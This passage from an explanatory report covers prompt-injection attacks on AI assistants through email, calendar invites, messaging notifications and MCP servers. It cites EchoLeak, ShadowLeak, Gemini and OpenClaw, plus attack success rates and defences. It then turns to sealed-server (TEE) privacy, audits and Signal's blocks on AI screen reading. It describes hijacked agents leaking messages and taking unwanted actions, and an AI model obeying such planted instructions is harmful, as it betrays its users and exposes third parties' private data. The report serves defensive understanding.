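### EchoLeak and other attacks by email and calendar

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The team showed that an outsider could make Copilot leak the organisation's confidential information by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case.

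Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with other material.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to act. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked this way.

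Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI product in use. That claim is doubtful, because Willison lists similar leaks that researchers had demonstrated in commercial products two years earlier. EchoLeak stands out because it required so little action from the victim.

ShadowLeak, a similar flaw, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to Gmail. A malicious email could lead the agent to send information from the inbox to an outside website. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so a theft might have left no trace on the user's computer or their employer's network. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that ShadowLeak was not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

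In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. They attacked only their own accounts. In some attacks, Gemini leaked emails or meeting details. In others, it deleted calendar events, started a video call that showed the user, or opened the windows of a smart home. The user only had to ask Gemini a question such as what was on the calendar that day.

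Nassi and colleagues also rated how serious each threat was, based on the harm it could do and how practical it was. The practicality score averaged six factors, including the equipment and expertise an attacker would need and how much the victim had to do. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk. These ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not measure how often such attacks happen.

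Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google added more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of web links and better detection of malicious instructions, and said that all users had these protections before the study came out. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's products. The researchers expected the protections to lower the risk to between very low and medium.

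### Attacks through messaging apps

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could steal WhatsApp messages through an AI agent. The agent used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools through programs called MCP servers. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to both a trustworthy WhatsApp server and an untrustworthy server from someone else.

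*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers used an untrustworthy server that appeared to offer a harmless tool. They got the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to another phone number. The agent sent the data through the WhatsApp tool the user had already approved, so it looked like an ordinary outgoing message. WhatsApp would have encrypted the message properly and delivered it to the attacker.

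In that version, the user had to install the untrustworthy server first. *WhatsApp MCP exploited* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes a second version that required only the ability to send the user a WhatsApp message. The second version is more worrying for Bob because he can choose what he installs but has less control over who writes to him.

The clearest case from 2026 involves Gemini on Android phones. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair, one of the researchers behind the invitation study, showed that Google's new protections could not withstand attacks through messaging apps. Text in a notification from WhatsApp, Signal, Slack, SMS or any other app that displays incoming messages could mislead Gemini. The attacker needed no malicious app on the phone.

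An attacker could change what Gemini said once the user asked it to read out notifications, which people often do while driving. In one demonstration, Gemini attributed the attacker's words to one of the user's real contacts, whose name the attacker didn't need to know. Signal would have shown the correct sender, but a driver listening to Gemini would have heard the wrong name.

In other demonstrations, the user also had to answer a harmless-sounding question before Yair could get Gemini to open the windows, start a video stream or save false information about the user in its long-term memory. Yair also had Gemini set up a daily task to read the user's recent messages. SafeBreach did not list stealing old chats among its results, so this case is better evidence of deception and unwanted actions than of data theft.

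SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that it had improved its detection of malicious text. Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, reports that Google made the fix on its servers and users did not need to update anything. Users who want to reduce the risk further can disconnect Gemini's Utilities app or turn off the Google app's permission to read and answer notifications.

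Yair reproduced almost all the kinds of harm from the invitation study that Google was thought to have fixed. The earlier estimate that Google's protections would reduce the risk to medium or below was therefore too optimistic, at least for the months before the second fix.

Researchers have also targeted OpenClaw, the open-source agent that can link to a WhatsApp account. Secure Blink describes how one researcher combined three flaws so that a WhatsApp message could lead to stolen passwords or keys and control of the computer running OpenClaw. An attacker with that control can reach everything on the computer, not just one conversation. OpenClaw's developers have patched all three flaws. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes another way to mislead the agent through a message, which the victim could not have seen.

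### Have criminals used these attacks?

All the cases above were research demonstrations. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers through EchoLeak, and researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the Gemini notification flaw against real people. The OECD's public database of AI incidents and hazards lists the Gemini flaw as *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), but a listing does not mean that anyone was harmed.

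The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because these attacks can be hard to notice. With EchoLeak, nothing on the employee's screen would have pointed to the email. With ShadowLeak, the data would have left from OpenAI's servers. Someone whose assistant leaked a chat might never connect the leak with a message from weeks earlier.

Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. SmarterArticles cites figures from the security company Check Point, which detected about five times as many of these injections in May 2026 as in March. By May, they made up almost 1% of all prompts the company observed.

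Those figures count the attempts that Check Point detected against AI systems in general, and some of the increase could come from better detection. The figures show that prompt injection is being attempted outside research, but they don't show that anyone has stolen encrypted messages with it.

### How often do attacks succeed?

AI companies now publish some of their own measurements in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The results vary greatly with the task, the number of attempts and the defences.

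| Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| The same | Up to 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | Up to 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| OpenClaw with five different models | 169 different attacks per model | 10.7% to 29.6% without the added defence |
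| OpenClaw in group chats only | 15 different attacks per model | 100% without the added defence |
| Three versions of GPT-5.6, with instructions hidden in content | Average across OpenAI's tests | 2.94% to 3.77% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as VentureBeat reports. The model resisted every attack as a coding tool in a restricted environment, but usually failed to when it operated a screen. Operating a screen is closer to what an agent that reads someone's messages does, so the higher figures are probably the better guide here.

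TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and indirect attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file. About 0.05% of the direct attacks worked on the largest version, Sol, compared with 3.77% of the indirect ones. A malicious message to Bob would be an indirect attack, so the higher rate is the relevant one. Both rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance that a particular user's data will be stolen.

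In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the test closest to Bob's situation. They ran OpenClaw on a real rented server and connected it to test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They tried 169 attacks through chats, emails, files and web pages. The attacks had five goals, including stealing protected information, sending out a summary of the inbox and transferring money. An attack counted as successful only if the malicious text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

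All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded with all five models. The attacks were simple. A group member the agent hadn't verified addressed it directly and asked for something its owner hadn't authorised.

Group chats account for most of the best model's failures. Its 10.7% total corresponds to 18 successful attacks out of 169. If these included all 15 attacks through group chats, only 3 of the other 154 succeeded, or about 2%. The worst model's 29.6% total corresponds to 50 successful attacks, so on the same assumption 35 of the other 154 succeeded, or about 23%. Better models therefore resisted many more attacks through emails and documents, but no more through group chats.

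The software around the models may be partly at fault. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program can pass a group message to the model in a role normally reserved for instructions. In that case, even a careful model would have trouble telling a stranger in the group from the agent's owner. A developer could correct that, so the 100% rate isn't necessarily a permanent feature of AI agents. The rate is also based on only 15 attacks and one OpenClaw setup.

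Zhao and colleagues then added a defence that filters what the agent reads and checks each action before the agent takes it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence blocked or held for human review every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. It interrupted only 1% of 899 actions in harmless tasks. But they tailored the defence to their own test and warn against treating the result as a general guarantee.

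The newest models may do better than any of these, because companies train each one on attacks that worked on earlier models. Companies' results are hard to compare. Anthropic and others use a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, which researchers built from a public competition with 1.8 million submissions. Most of the benchmark is secret so that companies can't train their models to pass it, but this also means outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

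### Why a low success rate can still matter

An attacker with a 3% success rate can keep trying, because sending even 100 messages costs almost nothing. The formula used earlier for group chats applies here, with attempts in place of people. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26% after 10 attempts, 78% after 50 and 95% after 100.

In practice, attempts are not independent, so the formula can exaggerate the danger, though repeated attempts still help the attacker. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 79% of the time with 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after only 8. The model evidently resisted repeated attacks in some situations and failed quickly in others.

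Safeguards reduced the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%. That would be a useful improvement in a spam filter, but it does little for Alice, because a single leak is enough to expose her test result. Some products advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security because attackers keep looking for the remaining 5%.

Attackers can also try one message on many people. If a message worked one time in a thousand, sending it to 100,000 users of the same assistant would compromise about 100 of them. A criminal looking for passwords or bank details may not care which 100. Someone targeting Bob in particular has to keep trying, and repeated strange messages might make him suspicious. David C recommends that developers watch for failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

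Real attacks face obstacles that tests may leave out. For an attack to work, Bob's assistant has to read the message, have access to something valuable and be able to send that out. The assistant may also ask him to confirm before it sends anything. Most criminals are less skilled than the researchers and automated systems that produce the attacks in these tests. But once someone finds a successful attack, others can copy it.

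### Can anyone eliminate the problem?

In December 2025, the NCSC and OpenAI both said that prompt injection will probably never go away completely.

In an article for the NCSC published on 8 December, David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. The article advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C recalls that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and fears that the same could happen with AI.

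ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that this raised doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

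OpenAI is more optimistic than the NCSC about how far it can reduce the risk. It trained an AI model to invent attacks on its own browser agent, rewarding the model when an attack worked. The model can test an idea in a simulation, see how the agent reacts and improve the attack before its final attempt. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeeded. In one of them, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox caused it to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

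This method gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, because its model has access to the agent's internal reasoning and they don't. But it finds only the attacks that the model generates, so it can make successful attacks rarer without proving that none are left. OpenAI says that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees "challenging".

The evidence from 2026 supports both organisations. OpenAI's August figures show low but non-zero success rates for attacks on its newer models, and Yair got past Google's first set of protections within months. SafeBreach blames the design of the assistants, in which one model handles both trusted instructions and outside text, and argues that patching individual attacks is not enough.

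The NCSC and OpenAI were describing what a model might be tricked into attempting. Developers can use ordinary software to limit what it is able to do, as a later section explains, so an assistant need not eventually leak. David C supports the rule that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a message from Mallory would be unable to open Alice's messages.

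Until assistants work that way, users can lower the risk by giving them less access and narrower tasks. OpenAI advises against asking an agent to go through all of a user's email and do whatever is needed, because such a broad request makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. It also tells users to check carefully what an agent is about to send, and to whom, before they approve it.

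## Can the AI processing be kept unreadable to the company that runs it?

Bob may want an AI summary of his chats without giving Alice's messages to the company that runs the model. Engineers can attempt this in three ways: run the model on Bob's phone, have a server compute on messages that stay encrypted, or have a server decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read the data inside it.

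### Running the model on the phone

If the model runs on Bob's phone, its maker never receives the messages. Alice and Bob have to trust the phone and its software, but they already do so whenever a messaging app decrypts their chat.

The main limit on running a model on a phone is the model's size, because the phone has to hold the parameters in memory while the model works. At four bits each, three billion parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a recent phone. A trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes, far more than any phone has.

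This limit is loosening. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, who criticised WhatsApp's AI features in a 2025 article for the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that local models are quickly getting smaller and more capable. They would still make a messaging app bulkier and run best on expensive phones. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, Gillmor calls local processing the baseline for privacy but warns that even a perfectly private model can mislead people. If it left out Alice's most important point when summarising her messages for Bob, he might never know.

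### Computing on encrypted messages

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Suppose Bob wants a server to add 5 and 8 without learning either number. He adds a secret random number to each, say 40 and 17, and sends 45 and 25. The server returns their sum, 70. Bob subtracts his two secret numbers, which total 57, and gets 13. (In a real system the numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that their size gives nothing away.)

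This toy version can only add. A language model also has to multiply, billions of times for each word, and fully homomorphic encryption supports both operations. But its ciphertexts contain random noise that grows with each operation, so the server has to repeatedly run a compute-intensive procedure to reduce the noise before it corrupts the answer.

De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues say in *AI Assistants* that this method offers the same confidentiality as end-to-end encryption because it relies on encryption throughout, but that it is far from practical for AI. In early 2025 or before, Zama estimated the cost at $5,000 per word. At that price, a 100-word summary would cost $500,000, or $500 if the cost had since fallen a thousandfold.

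Homomorphic encryption also wouldn't prove that the server ran the right model. And it wouldn't help an agent that has to book a table, because the restaurant needs a request it can read.

### Sealing part of a server

A TEE can run a large model at a practical cost because it works on plaintext. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the rest of the computer can't access. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, this design separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. For example, a cloud company can own the server while the processor's manufacturer is responsible for keeping the cloud company out.

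Bob's phone can't inspect a server in a data centre, so it relies on remote attestation. When the TEE starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The manufacturer's certificate lets the phone confirm that the key is genuine. Changing the software would change the fingerprint, so the phone can refuse to send anything to a server running unfamiliar software.

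Attestation identifies a program, but someone still has to examine the code to see whether it protects privacy. The fingerprint also has to cover everything that affects privacy, and on some services it doesn't. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) describes a check of Venice, a commercial AI service whose attestation was genuine but incomplete. One server built its code at startup instead of loading a fixed program that the fingerprint covered. The attestation also could not show whether someone had added a key that would let an administrator log in.

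| Where the model runs | What Bob has to trust | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| On his phone | The phone and its software | The size of the model |
| On a server, using encrypted data | The mathematics and the app on his phone | The cost |
| In a TEE on a server | The chip, the software in the TEE and the people with physical access to it | Flaws in the hardware or software can expose messages |

### How WhatsApp's Private Processing works

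WhatsApp's summaries use a TEE system called Private Processing. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains what happens when Bob asks for a summary of his unread messages:

1. Bob's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without saying whose.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see Bob's internet address but can't read the request. Meta receives the request without his address.
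3. Meta's gateway checks the credential and chooses a server without knowing who is asking.
4. The server sends its attestation. The phone checks that it comes from a genuine AMD processor and includes a random number the phone has just supplied. It also checks that Cloudflare, a third company, has recorded the software's fingerprint in a log. If a check fails, the phone sends no messages.
5. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the TEE hold. The TEE decrypts them, and the model writes the summary. If the work involves several TEEs, they check one another's attestations.
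6. The TEE encrypts the summary, returns it to the phone and clears the messages from its memory.

Hiding Bob's identity in the early steps makes it harder to attack him in particular. Suppose an attacker controlled one of 1,000 servers and Meta's system chose among them at random. One request from Bob would have a 0.1% chance of reaching that server, and 100 requests would have about a 10% chance. The attacker could read a thousandth of all requests but could not choose whose. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

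For some features, Bob's phone bypasses the relay for part of the exchange and communicates with the chosen server directly over Meta's network, so Meta may see his address. The messages stay encrypted. To stop anyone from steering Bob to a particular server, Meta relies on random selection and limits on repeated attempts.

The hardware also has gaps. Meta acknowledges that the memory on its Nvidia AI chips is not encrypted, and neither are the fast links between them. It argues that the data is still hard to intercept because of the chips' packaging, the speed of the links and the lack of suitable equipment on the market.

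### Incognito Chat and Side Chat

Private Processing at first handled only narrow tasks, such as summaries and writing suggestions. Incognito Chat, which Meta announced on 13 May 2026, extends the system to whole conversations with Meta AI. Meta planned to release it in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app over the following months. According to Quartz (2026), Incognito Chat uses a larger model than the earlier features and handled only text at launch.

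Meta can't review these conversations for dangerous requests, so the checks have to run inside the TEE. Christakis and Swire explain that the model can refuse a request, or separate safety software can block it, without Meta finding out. Meta's engineers also hide how much data passes between the main program and the safety software, because someone watching the amount might otherwise guess whether a request was blocked.

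Incognito Chat has no access to Bob's other conversations, so it receives information about Alice only if he provides it. A related feature, Side Chat, would give Meta AI access to his conversation with Alice. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promised Side Chat "in the coming months". In June 2026, WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* reported that a very small number of users had it and that WhatsApp had given no general release date.

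In the test version, Bob swipes left on his chat with Alice to open Side Chat, a private panel where he can ask what a message means or how to answer it. Alice can't see that he has done this. She can block Side Chat by turning on either disappearing messages or Advanced Chat Privacy in their chat, as long as Bob doesn't turn the setting off again.

By contrast, Meta could read the same question if Bob asked it by mentioning "@Meta AI" in the chat.

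### Apple, Google and Confer

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and it originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple publishes copies of that software for researchers to examine, along with the source code of some parts.

In June 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI would also use Google's hardware. Green finds the details "just a bit vague" but thinks Apple will mainly rely on Google's existing sealed servers and add its own controls over which models run on them. Bob would then have to trust Google's hardware and data centres as well as Apple's software.

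Google announced its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on AI chips that Google designs, in data centres that Google operates. Meta depends on AMD to vouch for its processors, but Google vouches for much of its own hardware, so fewer independent companies are in a position to catch a mistake or refuse to cooperate with an abuse.

Confer, an AI chatbot run by Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, is a much smaller service. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Constantin (2026) quotes him describing an ordinary chatbot as "a huge group chat with many, many more people". Marlinspike says that only users can read their chats with Confer. The service runs its models in TEEs and publishes code that outsiders can rebuild to check whether the result matches the fingerprint in the attestation.

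| System | Hardware | What outsiders can examine | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips | Program files, but not the models or their standing instructions | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, with Google hardware added in 2026 | Copies of the software and some source code, for the original Apple system | Any researcher |
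| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's own AI chips | A technical description, at launch | Mainly auditors chosen by Google, at launch |
| Confer | Server chips with TEEs | Source code | Anyone able to rebuild the software |

Publishing more code helps only if people examine it, and few users could do this themselves. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised to publish components of the system and reward researchers who found flaws. According to the current white paper, Meta offers the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Cloudflare records fingerprints of both too, so Meta can't replace them without leaving a trace.

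Cloudflare's log is also simpler than transparency logs built as Merkle trees. A Merkle tree combines pairs of fingerprints, level by level, into a single fingerprint for the whole log, which lets outsiders prove that nobody has altered or removed an earlier entry. Meta acknowledges that Cloudflare's log is an ordinary list, so users have to trust Cloudflare to maintain it honestly.

WhatsApp users can export a report of what their phone sent to Private Processing and which attestations it checked. The reports are off by default. They could help a researcher catch a discrepancy, but most people will never create one.

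### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security companies to examine the system. NCC Group (2025) began reviewing the message summaries in late January 2025. Christakis and Swire put the effort at 115 person-days. NCC Group examined the source code and confirmed that the service did not keep messages after answering a request. It also warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and Fastly not working together, since Fastly knows who sent a request and Meta knows where it went.

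The other audit took 12 weeks of work. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Trail of Bits says that Meta resolved 16 before launch, including all the high-severity ones, and partly addressed four. Meta chose not to fix the remaining eight, all low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons in the published report.

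One of the severe findings was that the attestation a server used to prove its identity to a phone contained nothing to show it was new. An attacker who broke into one TEE, even briefly, could have copied its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Phones would have accepted the fake server as genuine and sent it their users' messages.

Phones checked that the server's attestation was genuine but not that it was current. Meta fixed the flaw by having each phone supply a fresh random number that the server must include in its attestation. A copied attestation contains the wrong number, so the phone rejects it.

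Other severe flaws let a malicious insider supply the TEE with settings or hardware information that the fingerprint did not cover. The attacker could then have read messages while the attestation still looked valid. Trail of Bits attributes these flaws to Meta's implementation rather than to a fundamental problem with TEEs, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

Trail of Bits also reported some less dramatic problems. The system did not hide the length of the model's answers, which can reveal information even when the text is encrypted. Someone who recorded the encrypted traffic might be able to decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. Outside researchers also could not fully rebuild the software images to confirm that they matched the code. In April 2026, Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had made progress on this last problem but full reproducibility remained difficult.

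Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features only "with rigorous attention to implementation details". WABetaInfo overstates the auditors' findings when it reports that the audits "confirmed" strong privacy and security standards. Both audits describe the system as it was in 2025, before Incognito Chat. Meta now updates the basic software in its TEEs about once a week, so users have to rely on the phone's checks and the public log to verify versions released since the audits.

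### TEE.fail and physical attacks

Software checks cannot rule out attacks by someone who can open a server. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues made public an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected a probe between a server's memory and its motherboard. They built the equipment from ordinary parts for less than $1,000. The attack required physical access as well as control of the server's operating system, so no one could carry it out over the internet alone.

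The processor encrypts what it stores in memory, but the same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted output. The researchers could work out secret keys by watching for repeated patterns. The attack affected servers with DDR5 memory that used Intel's SGX and TDX protections or AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology Private Processing relies on.

On Intel machines, the researchers recovered keys used to sign attestations, which let an unprotected computer pass as a genuine TEE. They also used this to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips, without breaking into the chips themselves. On an AMD machine, they recovered a secret key from a program running inside the protected area.

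TEE.fail does not show that anyone has read WhatsApp messages this way. An attacker would need access to the right servers in Meta's data centres. Meta guards those servers, but it is also the company that end-to-end encryption is supposed to exclude. Meta's white paper says that the memory is encrypted so that nobody can inspect it, but TEE.fail shows that encryption does not guarantee this.

Trail of Bits had also pointed out that phones originally accepted attestations from any genuine AMD processor with the right software, not just those that belonged to Meta. An attacker could in principle have tampered with a server at home and presented it as one of Meta's. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines in an external log. This makes an attack by an outsider harder, but it does not protect against insiders, because the machines they could reach are already on the list.

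The public log would not expose a physical attack either. If Meta secretly changed the program, the fingerprint would change and researchers might notice, but a probe on the memory changes neither the program nor its fingerprint.

### Is a sealed server as good as end-to-end encryption?

Christakis and Swire call Private Processing the "closest functional equivalent" to end-to-end encryption for a service that has to compute on a server, but they explicitly say the two are not the same. Private Processing's privacy depends on the chip, the code, the manufacturer and the relay, whereas encryption between two people's phones depends on none of these. Christakis and Swire also say they have not assessed the technical quality of Meta's system, and cite TEE.fail as an example of what can go wrong.

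Gillmor, writing before Incognito Chat, is harsher, concluding that Meta could probably look at messages sent to its AI if it wanted to cheat or someone forced it to. This holds even if Meta has good intentions today, because a company can come under political pressure, receive a legal order or employ a dishonest administrator. Gillmor adds that AMD or Nvidia could also lose control of the keys used to verify their chips.

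Portnoy and Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation also doubted in September 2026 that TEEs resolve the conflict between AI and secure messaging. They contrasted companies' confidence in TEEs with the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption.

The two sides agree on most of the technical facts and differ mainly in what they compare a sealed server with. If Bob wants to ask a chatbot about his symptoms, Incognito Chat is clearly better than the usual alternative, a company that can read the question and keep it for weeks or years. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* adds that people who don't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask at all.

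Meta could not read Alice's message to Bob before he asked for a summary. Processing it on a sealed server adds a risk for her, even if a small one. If Bob's phone can write the summary itself, running the model there is the closest equivalent to end-to-end encryption.

Gillmor's objection about physical access is much stronger, especially after TEE.fail, than the one about Advanced Chat Privacy. Gillmor argues that Meta implicitly admits its AI features leak data, because this setting turns them off. But people may want AI kept out of a chat for other reasons, and WABetaInfo interprets Side Chat's absence from chats that use the setting as respect for that choice.

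How much an insider could learn depends on the attack. Probing a few servers would expose a random selection of messages, because the routing makes it hard to send Bob's request to a probed server. Someone who extracted a processor's signing key could do more damage, since many unprotected computers could then pose as that processor.

Green thinks Apple's system probably keeps the companies themselves out, and the same is likely true of the other systems when they are well built. Green leaves open whether such a system could stop Russian state hackers. For most users, keeping the companies out removes the most likely reader. A journalist whose source could go to prison has more reason to insist on a model that runs on the phone, or to use no assistant at all.

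### What a sealed server does not solve

A TEE keeps outsiders from reading what the model processes, but it does not control what the model does. If a malicious message hijacks Bob's assistant, the attestation will still be valid, because the server is running the program it should. The danger depends on whether the assistant has a way to send data out.

Meta's white paper is inconsistent about whether Private Processing sends data to outsiders. Its list of threats says that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, so a hijacked assistant cannot expose messages to outsiders. But a later chapter describes a web search feature that does share data. When a question requires current information, the model writes a search query based on the question and the conversation. The query leaves the TEE in plaintext and passes through Meta's ordinary servers to an outside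 search company.

Meta has limited how much can escape this way. The model can send at most five queries for each question, and each query can contain at most 100 characters. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, and Bob can see what the model searched for or turn the feature off. These are sensible precautions, but five queries can still carry 500 characters, far more than the 27 in Alice's message, "the test came back positive".

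The risk is greater in Side Chat, because the model can read a private conversation while it writes the query. In the version that WABetaInfo described, web search was on by default. A query's content can also identify someone. If it contained Alice's full name and illness, removing Bob's identity would do little to protect her privacy.

An agent that books tables or sends invitations has to reveal still more. Green points out that the company that designs an assistant may also run the search engine it uses, and could profit from detailed queries. That company could then learn a lot about Bob's private messages without looking inside the TEE. Green thinks that whether a model acts as a helpful agent, an advertising tool or a government spy depends mainly on its instructions. Meta keeps those instructions private, so outsiders can't check them.

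Limiting the ways an assistant can send data out helps, but it makes the assistant less useful. Green mentions a "lockdown mode" that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, which stops ChatGPT from searching the web because it might upload the user's confidential documents. An assistant that can only read and summarise is much safer than one that can contact other people, but it can't do tasks like arranging Bob's dinner.

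Sealing the servers also limits what the assistant can remember. When Bob asks a follow-up question, his phone, not Meta, supplies the earlier part of the conversation, and nothing carries over from one Incognito Chat to the next. If he is asking about a long illness, he may have to explain its history in each new chat. Christakis and Swire expect people who want an assistant that remembers them to choose a less private mode or another company's chatbot.

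Meta also has to improve its models mostly without these conversations, so Christakis and Swire expect some improvements to be slower and less precise.

Bob's phone could store the memory and send the relevant parts to the TEE with each question. Meta still couldn't read it, but his phone would hold a growing record of what Alice and his other friends had told him. Anyone who got into the phone could read that record, even after the original messages had disappeared.

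## Can a messaging app keep assistants out?

A messaging app can keep an assistant out only as far as the operating system allows. Signal controls what appears in its window, but Windows, Android or iOS draws that window on the screen, delivers Signal's notifications and controls which other programs can see them. The system's maker can build in an assistant and let it read the window without Signal's permission. Whittaker compares the three main consumer systems, made by Apple, Google and Microsoft, to oceans that every app has to swim in.

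None of the three gives developers a simple way to opt an app out of AI access, so Signal has had to adapt features meant for other purposes.

### The copyright flag that stops Recall

Signal first tried to keep out Microsoft's Recall, which saves snapshots of the screen on some Windows 11 computers. Windows lets an app flag its window as containing material under digital rights management (DRM), the technology film companies use to prevent copying. A flagged window appears blank in screenshots. In May 2025, Signal began flagging its window by default, as jlund explains.

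Microsoft confirms in *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* that Recall does not store DRM content, so Signal is relying on documented behaviour. But Microsoft controls what the DRM flag does and could change it.

Jlund complains that Microsoft released Recall without settings that let developers easily protect their apps. Microsoft could apparently have provided them, because it already kept private browsing windows out of Recall by default. Jlund asks for at least the same treatment for private messages.

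The flag that blocks Recall also stops Bob from taking a screenshot of a joke or a threat, and it may keep some screen readers and magnifiers from working properly. Signal therefore lets users turn the block off after a warning, but recommends that they first turn off Recall or add Signal to Recall's list of filtered apps.

### The blocks on phones

On 20 November 2026, Signal announced similar measures against the assistants built into iOS 27 and Android. On an iPhone, a new setting called "Block Siri AI" prevents all screenshots inside the app. In *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, Pogorelec (2026) tested the protection by taking a screenshot, which showed only the Signal logo on a white background.

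On Android, Signal waits until it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, then turns on an older setting called "Screen security", which also blocks screenshots. Pogorelec explains that many Android phone makers give apps no reliable way to detect attempted screenshots once the app has disabled them, so Signal built its protection around detecting assistants. This probably matters because an app that can't detect a failed screenshot can't tell the user why it failed or which setting to change.

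The Android method is less disruptive, since people who never use an assistant can keep taking screenshots, but it is less dependable because it works only if Signal detects the assistant. Keverenge notes in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning your chats* (2026) that Signal can't cover every Android device. Users who don't want to rely on detection can turn on Screen security themselves, which also hides their messages in the phone's list of open apps.

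In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) calls the change "a useful new barrier" and notes that users only have to update the app.

Signal's developers had to work out much of this themselves. Whittaker writes that they spent months on "forensic investigations" of Android and iOS to learn what happens when an assistant reads an app's data, because Apple and Google had not documented it well enough. A block based on such research could stop working if a system update changes how the assistant reads the screen.

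### What the blocks leave open

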